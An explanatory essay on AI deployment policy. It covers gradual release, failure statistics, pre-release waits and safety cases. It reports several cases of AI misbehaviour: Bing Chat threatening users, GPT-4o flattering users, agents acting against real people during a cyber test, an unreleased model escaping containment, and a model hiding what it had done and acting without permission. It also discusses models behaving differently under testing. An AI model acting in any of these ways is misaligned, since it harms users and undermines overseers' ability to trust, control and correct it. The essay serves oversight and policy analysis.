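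### The case for gradual release

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued for gradual deployment in a 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. It planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each through "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". The company expected to find faults while the systems were still weak and mistakes would do little harm. Governments and the public would see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves and have time to write rules.

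Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that society can oversee AI better when a company shares detailed analyses of its models' risks, and that other companies tend to copy responsible practices.

A small launch limits how many people a fault harms before the developer finds it. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and the developer needs a week to notice it and withdraw the model. The fault would harm 5,000 people in a launch to 500 million users, but only 50 in a launch to 5 million, which is still enough to reveal the problem.

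OpenAI's essay also acknowledged that the dangers of releasing models could come to outweigh the benefits, for instance if the models helped malicious people. It said the company would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment.

### What use and testing have revealed

Public use has exposed faults that developers missed or underrated. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes threatened them. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it. Other developers learned that such a fault was possible, but not what had caused it.

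OpenAI was more open about an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. Its standard tests and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

In 2026 several more serious faults appeared before release:

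- During a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, AI agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute had given them internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, and was able to resume most testing by 1 October, according to AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).
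- In August OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped from the isolated environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites preliminary evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.
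- On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was not always honest about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

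OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act on bad results. But it supports testing before release more than gradual release, because OpenAI found the faults before any customer had the model. The public account of those faults also comes from OpenAI itself, whose head of safety systems described them in an interview. As with the private testing of variants for leaderboards, outsiders cannot tell how many other models developers have quietly dropped.

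### How AI models differ from cars and devices

A new model is a new system, even if it keeps its predecessor's name. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing long tasks alone, but it was less honest than its predecessor and worse at staying within its instructions. A regulator who relied on the predecessor's record would have missed this. Regulators can limit a new version of a robotaxi to the streets where the old one drove, but a more capable model can take on new tasks for its existing users without anyone expanding what it is permitted to do.

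Exposure itself is easy to come by. By the zero-failure rule, a developer needs about 3 million conversations without a failure to show that failures affect fewer than one in a million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have that many in 43 minutes. The difficulty is in noticing failures, since a user who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with the illness that follows. If monitoring catches only a share d of failures, n conversations without a detected failure put the upper bound at

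p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If the developer's monitors catch 1% of failures, it would need 300 million conversations. It can estimate the catch rate by planting known failures among real conversations and counting how many the monitors catch, although planted failures may be easier to spot.

Failures are also correlated across a model's users, as they are across robotaxis in a fleet. If the model misreads a drug label for one patient, it will probably misread it for the next. Let m be the number of conversations about each kind of task, and let ρ measure how closely their outcomes match, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that n conversations are worth is

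nₑ = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

A million conversations spread over 10,000 kinds of task, with 100 on each, provide as much evidence as about 20,000 independent ones if ρ is 0.5, and only 10,000 if ρ is 1. If ρ is 1 and no failures are observed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, a hundred times higher than if every conversation were independent.

Good records from different firms are not fully independent evidence if their products run on the same AI model. A bank, a school and a hospital might each report a good year with an AI assistant, but if all three assistants share a model, one fault could affect them all. Regulators should therefore record which model and version each product uses. They should also plan for the withdrawal of a model, since switching off a faulty one could stop thousands of services on the same day.

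The gravest harms may be too rare to appear in early use. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even the whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful flights were compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 12%. Engineers had better evidence of the danger in the damaged seals they found after earlier flights, and they warned against launching in the cold. AI regulators should likewise pay more attention to near misses, such as an agent that gets past its controls but does no damage, than to the number of months without a disaster. Showing from experience alone that a catastrophe has less than a 1% chance of happening each year would take about 300 years without one.

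Other harms do not appear in early deployment because models cannot yet cause them. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, and watched for misuse. By the last stage it had seen no strong evidence of any. But GPT-2 struggled to stay on one subject for more than a few paragraphs, so the lack of evidence mostly reflected the model's limited abilities. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the absence of misuse does not show that its safeguards work, so the first model that can help has no relevant record.

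A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so good results before release may not predict how it behaves afterwards. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute's December report, found that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected.

### Developers as their own first adopters

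Developers often use a new model before they release it, for example to write code or help with research. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic recently said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

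The developer of a powerful model may therefore control its entire first track record. It decides what counts as an incident, keeps the logs and knows how much its staff used the model. Outsiders could compare Waymo's crash figures with police data and insurance claims, but they have no such records for an AI agent that ignores an instruction inside its developer's network.

A developer may also have reasons not to write things down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible danger can help the other side in court. Without a duty to keep records, a careful company could end up with more evidence against it than a careless one.

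Amodei's remedy is "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some. Evaluators can check for missing incidents only if they, rather than the company, choose which logs to read. A regulator would also want them to report total internal use and to be free to publish findings that the company dislikes.

### A wait between generations

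In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might lengthen. Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model follows its developers' intentions).

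The essay also outlines a federal law, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main terms:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
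- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

How much a wait reveals depends on how long it lasts and what people do during it. If a fault appears about once a month in ordinary use, and somebody is watching for it, the chance of seeing it at least once is 37% in 14 days, 86% in 60 days and 95% in 90 days. Unlike a stage gate, a wait ends on a set date even if the results are bad. Anthropic could turn its experiment into a stage gate by publishing the tests it will run in those 14 days and the results that would extend the wait.

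Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the waits but thinks they are too short. Using its model, the group projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. It also projects that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland says the 60-to-90-day projections are highly uncertain. They also measure only lost time, not what evaluators might learn during a wait. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

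Others object to who would set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This objection is strongest against the 14-day wait, which Anthropic sets, times and can abandon on its own, and weaker against a wait that an agency enforces.

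David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made nearly the opposite complaint. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he challenged the idea that companies need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's delay shows that they don't. But Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits alone may lose its lead. Investors did not seem worried at first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a longer wait.

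Amodei also appeals to Anthropic's track record, writing that it "validates the overall strategy" and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and calls its safety standard "woefully inadequate". A company's own list of its sacrifices has an obvious selection bias. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know about every decision in which safety and revenue conflicted, including those where the company chose revenue.

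### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

If early use reveals so little about the worst harms, a government must decide whether to wait for better evidence before it writes rules. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" rules. They called for research on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools. If a search engine gives a criminal the same help as a chatbot, restricting the chatbot will prevent little harm. A rule aimed at the wrong danger can also be costly and hard to repeal.

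Casper and colleagues reply that a government that waits for evidence will get a biased selection of it. Companies disclose what suits them, researchers study what is easy to measure, and nobody has data on harms that have not yet happened. Opponents of regulation have used calls for proof before. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

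The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning about motives, but it has its own selection bias, because people remember early warnings that came true better than those that did not. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies, which is a good reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which restrict what companies may do, from process rules, which require companies to document and report what they do. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering powerful models, having both the company and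 outsiders assess risks, monitoring models after release and reporting incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, testing, monitoring and incident reporting but, according to Casper and colleagues, did not specify what regulators should do about any of these. In the later *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and a partly different group wrote that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Both sides therefore want better records, and differ mainly on how urgently governments should compel companies to keep them and how much proof a stricter rule needs.

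Amodei's waiting period is a substantive rule because it forbids a use, but it also gives evaluators time to collect evidence, so it does not fit neatly into either category. A 60-day wait that expired after two years unless Congress renewed it would be a much smaller commitment than a ban. Both sides might accept it as a trial if companies had to publish what evaluators found during each wait.

### Which uses yield a usable record

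Early use is good evidence about a model when mistakes are fairly common, someone notices them quickly and no single mistake is a disaster. Regulators need a separate record for each use, because success at summarising contracts is little evidence of how the same model would behave with control of a company's servers.

| Use of the model | What early use can reveal | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
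| Summarising documents that staff check | Errors per document | Little, until staff stop checking |
| Advising patients under a doctor's review | How often doctors disagree | Follow-up of patients' health |
| Writing and running software | Unauthorised actions per task, if the logs are complete | Staged tests of rare, expensive mistakes |
| Research inside the developer | Incidents and near misses | Evaluators who can choose which logs to read |
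| Requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons | Attempts that safeguards caught | Tests of the model's abilities and safeguards before release |
| Acting against its developer's control | Early warnings | A safety case and tested ways to shut the model down |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risks are acceptable in a particular setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. If a model might help attackers, its developer could argue that it lacks the necessary skill or that its safeguards would stop it from helping. Each claim would need tests by people trying to disprove it.

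OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue certain kinds of frontier training. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. Lifland doubts that safety cases are the right basis for setting the pace of development now, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

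Early use can still help to test a safety case, because a single failure may refute a case that a thousand successes cannot confirm. If a developer argues that its agents cannot reach the internet without permission, for example, one agent that does so disproves the argument. The developer should state in advance which events would count against each claim and stop the affected use when one occurs.
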